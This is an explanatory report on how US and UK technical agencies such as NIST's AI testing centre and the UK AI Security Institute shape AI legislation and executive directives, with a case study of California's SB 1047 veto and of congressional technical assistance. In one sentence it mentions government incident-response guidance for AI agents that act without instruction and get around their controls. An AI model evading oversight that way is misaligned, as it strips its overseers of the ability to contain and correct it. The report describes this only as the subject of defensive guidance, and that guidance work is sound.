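# How Technical Agencies Influence AI Laws and Government Directives in the United States and the United Kingdom

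## What technical agencies are and how they reach lawmakers

A technical agency is a government body whose main asset is expertise. Its staff test products, take measurements or write standards, and it usually has no power to punish anyone who ignores the results. Governments have long had such agencies for weights and measures and for cryptography. Since 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom have each also run one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Very few lawmakers in either country could examine the AI systems they are writing rules for, which gives people who can a chance to influence those rules. Influence here means a difference in a law or directive that would not exist without the agency's action. A directive is an instruction from a head of government or a minister that binds officials without a new statute.

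A regulator may know as much as a technical agency, but it also has legal power. The US highway safety regulator, for example, runs cars with crash test dummies into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards, as the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke explains in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The American centre that tests AI models relies on developers to volunteer, and it prescribes nothing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the absence of regulatory powers among the basic traits of the American, British and Japanese institutes. It contrasts them with the European Union's AI Office, which evaluates models but also regulates the whole European AI market.

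The United States has no AI regulator to back its testers, either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had not enacted a law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI as of June 2025. The offices that hold most of the federal government's knowledge about advanced models therefore cannot compel anyone to act.

### The agencies

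The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its present powers also come from statute. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, lists these powers, starting with title 15, section 272 of the US Code. NIST's page *Super intelligence* describes the agency's AI guidelines as voluntary and the international standards it supports as "voluntary and market-driven". NIST's best-known AI product is the AI Risk Management Framework, which organisations can use to find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

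NIST houses a small AI testing centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. This report calls it CAISI throughout, after its second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. According to the task list on NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's lead role in national security work is limited to unclassified evaluations and to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The list also covers the capabilities and security flaws of foreign models.

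The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work to CAISI with about eight times the budget, according to the Associated Press. Neither can regulate. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) contrasts CAISI, which nobody has a legal duty to heed, with UK AISI, which feeds its findings into regulation and works alongside the UK's cyber security agency.

Three security bodies also play a role. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has its own centre for AI security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is partly an adviser and partly a regulator, because it can give orders to other federal civilian agencies. In June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it told them to patch software flaws in order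 of risk. The British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and mostly advises.

### Names, parent departments and legal basis

Neither AI institute owes its existence to a statute, and both have changed shape since 2023.

| From | Country | Name | Parent department | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government announcement |
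| September 2023 | UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | Same | Government decision |
| November 2023 | UK | AI Safety Institute | Same | Government decision |
| 1 November 2023 | US | US AI Safety Institute | Department of Commerce, inside NIST | Department's decision, at the President's direction |
| February 2025 | UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision |
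| 3 June 2025 | US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department of Commerce, inside NIST | Commerce Secretary's statement |
| July 2026 | UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Prime Minister's decision |
| Autumn 2026 | US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Department of Commerce, inside NIST | Executive branch decision, after an order on terminology |

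November 2023 is the best date for the decision to create the US AI Safety Institute, and early 2024 is the best date for when it first had staff. Press accounts disagree about when it began. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts it in late 2024, while the trade publication MeriTalk puts it in 2023. The government's own wording explains some of the disagreement. In its announcement, which Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates to 1 November 2023, the Department of Commerce (2023) wrote that NIST "will establish" the institute. Three months later, the department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named the first director, used both "will be established" and "was established". Late 2024 cannot be right, because by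 October of that year Araujo and colleagues could already describe an institute with $10 million and around a dozen staff.

Araujo and colleagues trace the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, renamed in September, and turned into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute the week of the summit.

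A body's legal basis determines who can change it and how easily. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave tasks to the Department of Commerce, which set up the institute to help carry them out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute survived because a department can keep an office running without an executive order, but the new Commerce Secretary could rewrite its terms, and he did. The 2023 announcement had included standards for safety and for authenticating AI-generated content. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre a new list of tasks, which included assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Congress did not vote on any of these steps. The change of name in 2026 made less difference,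 since the six tasks on the centre's current page are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The same is true in the UK. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from July 2026, reports that the Prime Minister moved responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office and split its old department's other functions among several ministries. A body with statutory footing, meaning that legislation establishes it and sets its duties, would be harder to reorganise this way because a later government could not end it by decision alone.

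### What the instruments can and cannot do

Advice from a technical agency can end up in several kinds of legal text, which differ in who can write them and who must obey them.

A statute is a law that the legislature passes. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must approve it, and the President normally signs it. In the United Kingdom, a statute is an Act of Parliament, which needs the approval of the Commons and ordinarily the Lords, and then royal assent. A statute can bind companies and citizens, create an agency and authorise its spending, and it lasts until the legislature changes it.

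An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and a successor can revoke it with a signature. A simple example is the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), or Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". NIST began rewriting its pages in response.

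A president can change what federal websites call AI by executive order, but changing the legal definition takes a bill. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* points out that Congress has defined "artificial intelligence" in title 15 of the US Code, and that the definition stands until Congress amends it. The President therefore instructed the White House science adviser to draft a proposal for new statutory language within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

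British prime ministers and their ministers can direct officials and reorganise departments by decision, as the July 2026 changes show, though these decisions are not called executive orders.

Secondary legislation lies between the two. An Act of Parliament can give a minister the power to fill in details later through regulations, which usually take the form of a statutory instrument and have the force of law. Parliament can usually approve or reject them but not amend them. The American equivalent is a rule or regulation that a federal agency issues under a power Congress gave it, normally after publishing a draft for comment. A technical agency's advice often fits more naturally in these regulations than in the parent act, since they tend to contain the thresholds and test methods.

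Voluntary guidance is not legally binding. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without instruction and get around the controls on them during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, including confirming containment before an agent resumes work and notifying the government. Guidance has one practical advantage over the other instruments: an agency can write it without waiting for a legislator or minister to want it.

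### Who the agencies answer to

An American technical agency advises both the President and Congress, and either can punish it for advice they dislike. The President chooses the Commerce Secretary and the head of NIST, with the Senate's consent, and can redirect their staff. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there, to work under the science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Congress writes the statutes, sets the budget and can demand answers, and in August it had begun asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test reports. Neither the President nor Congress can easily legislate without the other. As Rob Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 of 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and 67 senators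 and 290 members of the House to override a veto. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) records, but by Wiblin's count they will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republican senators to pass an ordinary AI bill and eleven to override a veto.

A British agency has a single line of command. UK AISI's staff are civil servants who work for ministers, and the ministers sit in Parliament, where their party normally has a majority in the Commons. Commons rules give government business precedence at most sittings, while backbench MPs' bills compete for a handful of Fridays. If the institute persuades its minister, and ministers in other departments agree, the minister can usually get a clause through Parliament. If it doesn't, it has few other routes to Parliament. MPs and peers can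 propose amendments, and select committees can call officials as witnesses, but by convention those officials speak on behalf of their ministers. Smaller majorities and rebellions sometimes loosen this control.

### Four routes into a law or directive

Technical agencies reach lawmakers most directly by advising on draft bills. Before a vote, agency specialists can tell a congressional committee or a minister's bill team that a definition covers the wrong systems, or that no existing test could check whether a duty in the bill has been met. Outsiders rarely see these exchanges.

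Reusable guidance influences law less directly. NIST publishes a voluntary framework for companies, and a legislature may later name it in a statute, for example in a safe harbour, a clause that protects companies that followed a named standard. NIST is still adding guidance, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system's help adds to what a person can do.

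Test results reach governments faster than bills do, so they influence directives most, though legislators want them too. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the House science committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that CAISI's evaluations were essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", the agencies that already oversee particular industries.

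Finally, a legislature can pass a law that requires officials to consult the agency, or requires the agency to produce something they use. Obernolte is trying to do this for CAISI. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced the bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill was still making its way through Congress in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency, and recommend to Congress what further authority it should have.

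## How to tell whether an agency changed a law

If NIST advises a congressional committee to define "AI agent" in a particular way, and the committee's bill contains that definition, NIST may have changed the bill. But the committee's staff may already have chosen the same wording, or NIST's officials may have proposed it because they knew the staff would accept it. In all three cases, the public record shows advice followed by a bill that matches it. Identifying NIST's influence requires comparing the bill with the one the committee would have written without the advice, which cannot be observed.

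Agency officials also choose what to ask for. If a chairman's aide tells them that mandatory testing has no chance, they may leave it out of their comments. Their advice will then have a high success rate, mostly because they are good at predicting what the chairman wants.

### The argument over legislative control

Scholars have argued about a version of this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with American regulators as the example. Many observers then thought that the agencies ran themselves, because Congress seldom held oversight hearings, paid little attention to agency budgets and appointments, and often knew little about what the agencies did.

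In 1982 the economists Weingast and Moran argued in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that a Congress in firm control of an agency would look just as quiet as one that had lost control. On their account, committees reward obedient agencies with money, shape appointments well before the confirmation hearing, and have staff who keep an informal watch. Hearings and investigations are a punishment that takes a lot of time, and a committee with a credible threat rarely has to carry it out.

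To distinguish between the theories, Weingast and Moran tested whether an agency's decisions shift when its overseers' preferences shift, as they should if Congress is in control. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and measured senators' preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. From 1964 to 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer law, the Truth in Lending Act, and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses.

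Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. In 1979 Congress held hostile hearings and began to curb the FTC's powers. Weingast and Moran thought the new subcommittee was reversing its predecessor's policy, whereas most commentators thought Congress was finally reining in a runaway agency.

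According to the summary in adambrown.info's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected in 1987 that this kind of argument shows only how control could work. He added that institutions besides Congress also influence agencies.

Scholars of bureaucratic autonomy go further and argue that agencies sometimes lead. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) defines autonomy as officials doing what they want and politicians deferring to them despite preferring something else. Unlike the FTC case, the book's opening example includes opposition on the record. In 1903 the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, denounced a plan by the government's chief forester, Gifford Pinchot, to move the national forest reserves into Pinchot's own department. Key members of the House Public Lands Committee voted with Cannon, so Pinchot wasn't asking for what they already wanted. By 1905, after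 Pinchot had won over much of the press and a wide range of interest groups, the same members backed the transfer, and it passed. Something else could have changed their minds in those two years, though. Carpenter used more than 50,000 pages of primary documents to trace what agencies did in this period.

I find it hard to say which side is right, and they are partly answering different questions. Weingast and Moran show that the FTC's caseload followed its overseers' views, but not where those views came from. In their own account, the FTC and its overseers are hard to separate. Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. When the same person writes a law and later administers it, there may be no answer to who persuaded whom. In easier cases, the most useful evidence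 is what lawmakers wanted before the agency spoke.

### Four checks

A practical way to tell whether an agency changed a law is to check the timing, the wording, the agency's access to the people who decided, and other possible causes. The first three help show whether the agency could have influenced the law, but only checking the other causes shows whether the law would have been different without the agency.

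An agency's advice cannot have produced a clause that was written before the advice was given. Dated drafts, comment letters and hearing transcripts can show whether the agency took its position before the lawmakers took theirs. Congress publishes successive versions of a bill, so a reader can often find the version in which a clause first appeared.

The dates of public documents can mislead, because officials may have advised a committee by telephone months before their agency published anything. An agency can also go first because legislators pushed it to. The FTC claimed the power to write general consumer protection rules before Congress confirmed it in 1975, but Weingast and Moran note that three members of Congress had spent five years working to pass the 1975 act, and that most of the rules that later caused trouble began in Congress or at its urging. Inside a ministry, there may be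 no version of a policy that predates officials' influence. Research reviewed in Bach's *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas* finds that ministry officials help to define the problem and design the options, so their views can be in the first draft.

One sign that an agency changed a law is that the agency's wording or numbers reappear in it. Comparing texts side by side works best with something distinctive, such as an unusual number or a copied mistake, because common phrases like "best practices" prove very little. A match also has to be traced to the right source. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill from 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same number and phrase, so the match points to the White House, and crediting NIST would require further evidence.

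A lack of matching wording is also weak evidence that an agency had no influence, because legislative drafters rewrite ideas in their own style. If an agency persuades a committee to delete a clause, readers can see the change only by comparing the final law with an earlier draft.

One test is whether the agency's view reached the person who decided. This requires identifying that person, who might be a committee chairman, a minister, or the aide who wrote the clause. Witness lists, official diaries, emails released under freedom of information laws, and the "cc" line of a letter can help. But the decision-maker may not have read a document they received, and an agency that appears nowhere in the record may have reached them through an ally.

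Evidence of whether the law would have changed without the agency includes lawmakers' earlier votes and statements, lobbying by others, and what happened to similar bills in places where the agency played no part. The strongest evidence is a case in which someone opposed a measure on the record, heard from the agency, and then switched with no other new pressure in between.

Interviews are often the only way to learn about private conversations, but interviewees can have reasons to misstate an agency's role. Legislators may credit experts to make a political decision look neutral. Agency staff may exaggerate their role to defend a budget, or play it down to avoid seeming political. It helps to interview people who lost the argument as well. If an agency and a powerful industry ask for the same clause, and either request would have been enough, then strictly speaking the agency made no difference,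 even if its advice was good.

### What records of witnesses can show

Committee hearings are the most visible place where officials advise Congress, and they leave records that researchers can count. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. About 25% of the witnesses were federal officials, the largest of the study's 18 witness groups.

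One study measured what witnesses contributed by calculating the share of each person's testimony in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 that consisted of words associated with analysis. Officials and researchers scored highest. In testimony of average length (about 1,900 words), an official used around 32 more of these words than an ordinary citizen did. The measure is crude because a witness can use analytical words and still be wrong or ignored.

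The study is more useful as evidence of who gets invited to testify. Officials made up a smaller share of witnesses at House legislative hearings when the president's party did not control the chamber. The difference was 2.6 percentage points, or about 7.5% of their average share, and appeared mainly on issues the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. Committees invited more researchers and more witnesses from within Congress instead.

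A second study by the same team, *Bureaucrats in Congress* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), suggests that officials also say less of substance in years of divided government. The study used a model, trained with the help of human coders, to recognise falsifiable statements about policy. Officials made significantly fewer of these statements in those years, with no significant difference between political appointees and career staff. Other witnesses showed no such drop, which makes it less likely that hearings had become less serious.

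The number of times CAISI's staff testify would be a poor measure of their influence, because it depends partly on whether the president's party controls the committee. If the opposing party won the House, committees would probably invite slightly fewer executive branch witnesses, even if their advice were as good as before.

Ban and colleagues also found that committees invite officials more often to hearings that have no bill attached. Legislators are probably easiest to persuade at that stage, but persuasion is also hardest to trace then because there is no bill text to compare with the testimony.

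One partial test of what happens without an agency uses the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until the new Republican House majority eliminated its funding in 1995. It compares the two House committees that had relied on the office most with the other committees, before and after the office lost its funding. In those two committees, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24% relative to the earlier average. Because only two committees were affected, other changes in 1995, including cuts to committee staff, could explain some of the drop. The comparison also measures only who testified, and nobody has shown that losing the office changed a particular law.

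The evidence in a 2026 preprint, *Agenda Influence Under Information Asymmetry*, is also about agencies' access. The preprint covers 20 policy areas from 1973 to 2016 and finds that access varies a great deal with circumstances. Agencies with strong policymaking capacity gained disproportionate access during sudden bursts of attention, but only when one party controlled both branches.

### The SB 1047 veto

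In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 and mentioned CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in his explanation. The case is useful because the mention makes it look as if the agency influenced the veto.

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained above the 10^26 threshold at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, write and follow a safety protocol, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August.

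In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. Newsom wrote that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The message mentions CAISI once, in the ninth of eleven paragraphs, where Newsom wrote that any California approach must rest on evidence and that the institute "is developing guidance on national security risks". The next sentence describes risk analyses by California's own agencies, and Newsom called these "just a few examples" of expert work under way.

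CAISI was working on guidance before the veto, but it has no known public position on SB 1047 whose date could be compared with the veto's. Either side could cite NIST's work, and the two sides disagreed about whether the guidance existed. On 7 August Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill relied on guidance from industry and NIST that "does not yet exist", in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had released some in July. The July release included CAISI's draft on the misuse of advanced models, which was still open for comment. An earlier version of the bill had defined "covered guidance" to include NIST's, according to an analysis by the California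 Senate Judiciary Committee.

The wording of Newsom's veto message is a better clue, and it suggests that the agency was not the source. Newsom wrote that CAISI's guidance would "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Lofgren's letter of 7 August uses the same seven words to describe the kind of AI governance that Lofgren supported, so the phrase most likely came from the congressional side of the argument. Newsom's message also calls NIST the "National Institute of Science and Technology", a mistake that NIST's staff would probably have corrected. CAISI's current task list also includes the phrase "demonstrable risks", but the Commerce Department issued that list in 2025, months after the veto.

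Other opponents were also repeating Lofgren's claims about NIST, which were spreading without the agency's help. Two days after her letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised her opposition and shortened her sentence about guidance so badly that "does not yet exist" seems to describe NIST itself.

As for access, Newsom obviously knew that CAISI existed, and Lofgren's views reached him by letter. Eight House Democrats from California wrote to him on 15 August, and Government Technology reported that they urged a veto. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly, with a copy to Newsom, that the standards and tests the bill depended on were "significantly underdeveloped". They added that their staff regularly talked to experts at federal agencies, including the Department of Commerce, which houses NIST. So it's possible that a NIST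 official's view that the science was immature reached the governor through committee staff, but I know of no evidence that it did. Emails between the department and the committee, or interviews with the staff, could show whether it did.

The veto has many other possible causes. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference of concerns about a "chilling effect" on the industry and said "I don't want to lose that" about California's lead in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. KQED reported that lobbyists on both sides pressed the governor's office heavily in the final month, and a political scientist it interviewed suggested that Newsom may have vetoed the bill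 as the safer choice amid so many industry warnings.

If CAISI had not existed, Newsom would still have had the objection about scope, the worry about industry and the letters from Congress. Removing the sentence about the institute from his message would not weaken its main argument. Newsom also did not accept that the federal work made state law unnecessary, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". CAISI's work may have made the veto slightly easier to defend, since Newsom could point to experts who were already working on the problem. But that is a much weaker claim than that CAISI caused the veto, and there is little evidence even for that.

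There is stronger evidence that another group of advisers shaped what California did next. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), published on the day of the veto, named three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who would help the state develop its own rules. It did not mention CAISI. Their working group published its final report in June 2025, and the California Assembly Privacy Committee (2025) described Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, the three said it moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report (California Governor's Office, 2025).

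The evidence on timing, wording and access suggests that the group influenced SB 53, but there are other possible causes. Newsom had chosen these advisers after rejecting a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the committee described SB 53 in its analysis as "much narrower" than that bill. He might have signed a lighter bill whatever the report recommended.

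## Advising Congress on a draft bill

When a congressional aide drafts a bill that would affect a federal agency, the aide often sends the agency the text and asks for comments. Officials call the agency's reply technical assistance. Most requests arrive before a member introduces the bill, so the first public version may already contain the agency's wording. Comparing published versions will not reveal this, and both sides expect the exchange to stay confidential.

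Most of what outsiders know about this practice comes from two studies. In 2015 the law professor Christopher Walker examined it for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. *Legislating in the Shadows* (Walker 2016) describes more than sixty hours of interviews with officials at about twenty agencies. Ten agencies, including the Department of Commerce, took part on the record. The participating agencies then answered an anonymous forty-question survey. The survey percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten respondents, so "60%" probably means six agencies.

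In August 2026, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, published a smaller study, *Reading the TA leaves* (Patarino, Apter and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a survey of current and former federal employees, interviews with 15 people who had been involved in technical assistance, and a working group of former congressional staff and agency liaisons. The study describes a typical process but does not measure how often each step happens, and its interviewees contradicted each other about basic rules.

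Neither study can show how much an agency's comments changed a particular bill. Walker heard only from the agencies, as the published response *Contextualizing Shadow Conversations* points out, and confidentiality kept him from examining their advice.

### From request to reply

A request can come from a committee's staff or an individual member's office. Members' offices often ask before they introduce a bill, while committees tend to ask when they are considering advancing one. Agencies generally answer committees first, because a committee's interest means the bill may advance. Staff usually have some text already, though a few send only a list of specifications and ask the agency to write the first draft.

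The agency's legislative affairs office normally receives the request. NIST's office coordinates the agency's activities with Congress and provides information on legislation affecting it, according to NIST's *Congressional and Legislative Affairs*. Cate Johnson, whom NIST's *Catherine "Cate" Johnson* lists as director of legislative affairs, was previously a staff director on the House science committee's research and technology subcommittee. Such experience is useful because the agencies in Walker's survey rated a strong working relationship with the aide as the most important of eight factors in whether Congress accepts their advice.

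NIST's parent department, the Department of Commerce, also gets involved. Its *Legislative Activities* (1963), an order still on the department's website, directs staff to report congressional requests for technical assistance on legislation to the department's General Counsel immediately. Its *Legislative and Intergovernmental Affairs* (2009) classes commentary on pending bills as "significant", so the department's lawyers, press office and legislative affairs staff all review a written reply, which the director of NIST can sign.

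The legislative affairs office then passes the draft to the agency's experts. At CAISI, these would be the people who run evaluations. Patarino and colleagues divide the experts' comments into policy, implementation and political feedback. Suppose that a bill would require CAISI to test every advanced AI model within 30 days of its release:

- Policy feedback would address whether the text achieves the sponsor's aim. The definition of "advanced" might miss the models that the sponsor is worried about.
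- Implementation feedback would address whether CAISI could do the work. It might lack the staff or the legal right to obtain the models.
- Political feedback would address whether the bill fits the administration's priorities, such as a preference for voluntary testing.

Technical assistance is not supposed to include political feedback, because the White House has a separate process for taking positions on bills. But an expert who dislikes a bill may find more technical problems with it.

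If offices disagree, for example because two want the same new duty, the legislative affairs office can call a meeting or ask senior officials to decide. The agency's general counsel usually gives final clearance, and the legislative affairs office sends the reply to the aide. Most agencies won't tell anyone else in Congress about the reply, including the other party's staff on the same committee.

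Interviewees told Patarino and colleagues that the whole process generally takes between three weeks and three months, though an agency can answer an urgent request in days. The interviewees thought a comprehensive reply needed at least three weeks. The aide may not have that long if the committee is about to vote.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, may get involved when a draft bill affects several agencies, because one of its jobs is to settle disagreements between them. It often plays no part when a bill concerns only one. Its involvement can add weeks, so agencies may be reluctant to seek it. AI bills are likely to run into this problem. For example, the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and a Democratic colleague released in June 2026, would give joint work to NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, FedScoop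 reported. NIST's comments on a bill like that are more likely to go to OMB than its comments on a bill about NIST alone.

### Technical and substantive advice

OMB's Circular A-19 contains the main rules on what agencies may tell Congress about legislation. Under the current version (OMB, 1979), an agency must submit its draft bills, testimony and written views on pending bills to OMB for a review known as clearance before they leave the executive branch. OMB sends the document to other affected agencies and compares it with the President's policies. An agency may not send Congress a draft bill that conflicts with those policies. The formal rule for written views on someone else's bill is looser, since an agency may keep an opinion that OMB disagrees with if its letter includes OMB's advice.

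Circular A-19 allows an agency to write a bill for a committee or member without clearance, as a "drafting service", if its covering letter states that the work does not commit the agency or the administration to a position. Agencies treat comments and suggested edits the same way, and usually attach a standard disclaimer. They are supposed to tell OMB about each request while they are working on it, but Walker found that they generally don't, and that OMB doesn't ask.

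Officials therefore distinguish between "substantive" activity, which needs clearance, and "technical" activity, which does not. NIST would need clearance to tell a committee that it supported mandatory testing of AI models, but not to tell an aide that the bill's definition of an AI model would also cover a spreadsheet. Many comments are harder to classify, and one official told Walker that the distinction was "a smell test". The Circular does not explicitly define either category, as ACUS noted when it adopted recommendations based on Walker's work.

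Aides who ask for help also make it harder to separate technical help from policy advice, because they often want to know whether the agency thinks the bill is a good idea. Every agency in Walker's survey agreed or somewhat agreed that aides often really wanted this opinion. Some aides also hope to tell their boss that the agency has worked on the bill.

Telephone calls let officials answer without going through clearance. The Circular defines an agency's views as including written statements and testimony, so OMB has nothing to review after a call. Walker quotes an official interviewed for Shobe's *Agencies as Legislators*, who explained that policy comments had to pass through more layers of bureaucracy, and that the way to avoid them was to "pick up the phone". Several of Walker's interviewees also tried to avoid email. However, his survey suggests that calls supplement written advice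 more than they replace it. All the respondents said their agency usually or often sent written comments, but only 60% said the same of oral ones.

In March 2025, OMB's director reminded agencies that clearance covers informal talking points on a bill and answers to written questions after a hearing (Vought, 2025, *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*). The memo mentions neither telephone calls nor the drafting service. The Department of Commerce does require its staff to tell its legislative affairs office immediately about any telephone inquiry on a significant matter, which includes pending legislation. It is not publicly known how closely NIST's staff follow this rule.

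An agency can change what a bill does without taking a position on it. Suppose a committee asks NIST about a clause under which CAISI "shall test" every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. NIST might reply, correctly, that the clause would miss small models with dangerous abilities, and suggest that CAISI test the models "that the Director determines to pose significant risks". This would fix a flaw in the bill, and the reply's disclaimer that NIST takes no position on the bill would be accurate. But the director would then choose which models to test, and could choose very few.

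Many of Walker's interviewees said they wanted to preserve their agency's "flexibility" and existing authority, and some encouraged aides to draft broadly for that reason. None said they tried to make statutes ambiguous. They also helped aides for reasons that had little to do with power. Aides often proposed text that duplicated or conflicted with existing law, and the agency would have to work under that text if it passed. Answering nearly every request also gave agencies early warning of what Congress was planning.

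Walker reports that 96% of the 54 agency staff in Shobe's study said Congress always or often accepts their technical comments. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the staff were describing their own success and a "technical comment" can be as small as a corrected cross-reference.

Most of the agencies in Walker's survey thought their advice fared better if they gave it before the bill was introduced, and if they sent specific edits instead of general comments. According to Patarino and colleagues, however, agency staff generally don't offer such edits unless Congress asks for them, so an aide who wants the agency's exact wording should request it.

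Party politics can also affect the advice. Agencies told Walker that they answer requests from both parties, but about half of Shobe's respondents said their dealings with congressional staff from the party opposing the President were often or always different. One said the department would not help improve a bill it strongly opposed.

### Testimony, briefings and staff on loan

Testimony is easier to trace than technical assistance, but Congress learns less from it about what an agency's experts think, because OMB clears it. At the January 2026 hearing where Obernolte praised CAISI's evaluations, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, expressed the administration's support for writing the centre into law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Kratsios wanted the centre to focus on standards.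 A committee would have had to ask CAISI's staff privately to learn whether they agreed with that emphasis.

OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025) quotes a rule that lets an official ask Congress for more funding, or recommend how to meet the government's financial needs, only when either chamber requests it. An expert who thinks a bill gives CAISI too much work for its budget therefore has to be especially careful about volunteering a figure. An aide can make this easier by asking what resources the bill would require.

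Private briefings let experts explain a subject before anyone has settled on a bill. ACUS recommends them because many aides do not know an agency's existing laws well. Patarino and colleagues' interviewees also wanted regular closed-door meetings, since it is hard to build trust if the two sides talk only when a request is urgent. Briefings on AI may matter more while CAISI is not publishing its test reports. NIST has advertised for someone to lead the development of testimony, briefings and reports to Congress and to anticipate how legislators would react. It has also advertised a post overseeing its annual legislative agenda, which suggests that it plans what to ask Congress for, though any bill of its own would need clearance.

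Agencies also lend employees, known as detailees, to congressional committees, usually while continuing to pay them. According to Walker, more than 200 officials worked in Congress as detailees during 2013 and 2014. A detailee can help write a bill and advise the committee's staff every day without sending a formal reply through the agency, which makes the detailee's influence especially hard to separate from the committee's own preferences. The Department of Commerce tracks all its employees on loan to Congress, so its records would at least show who was there when a bill was being written.

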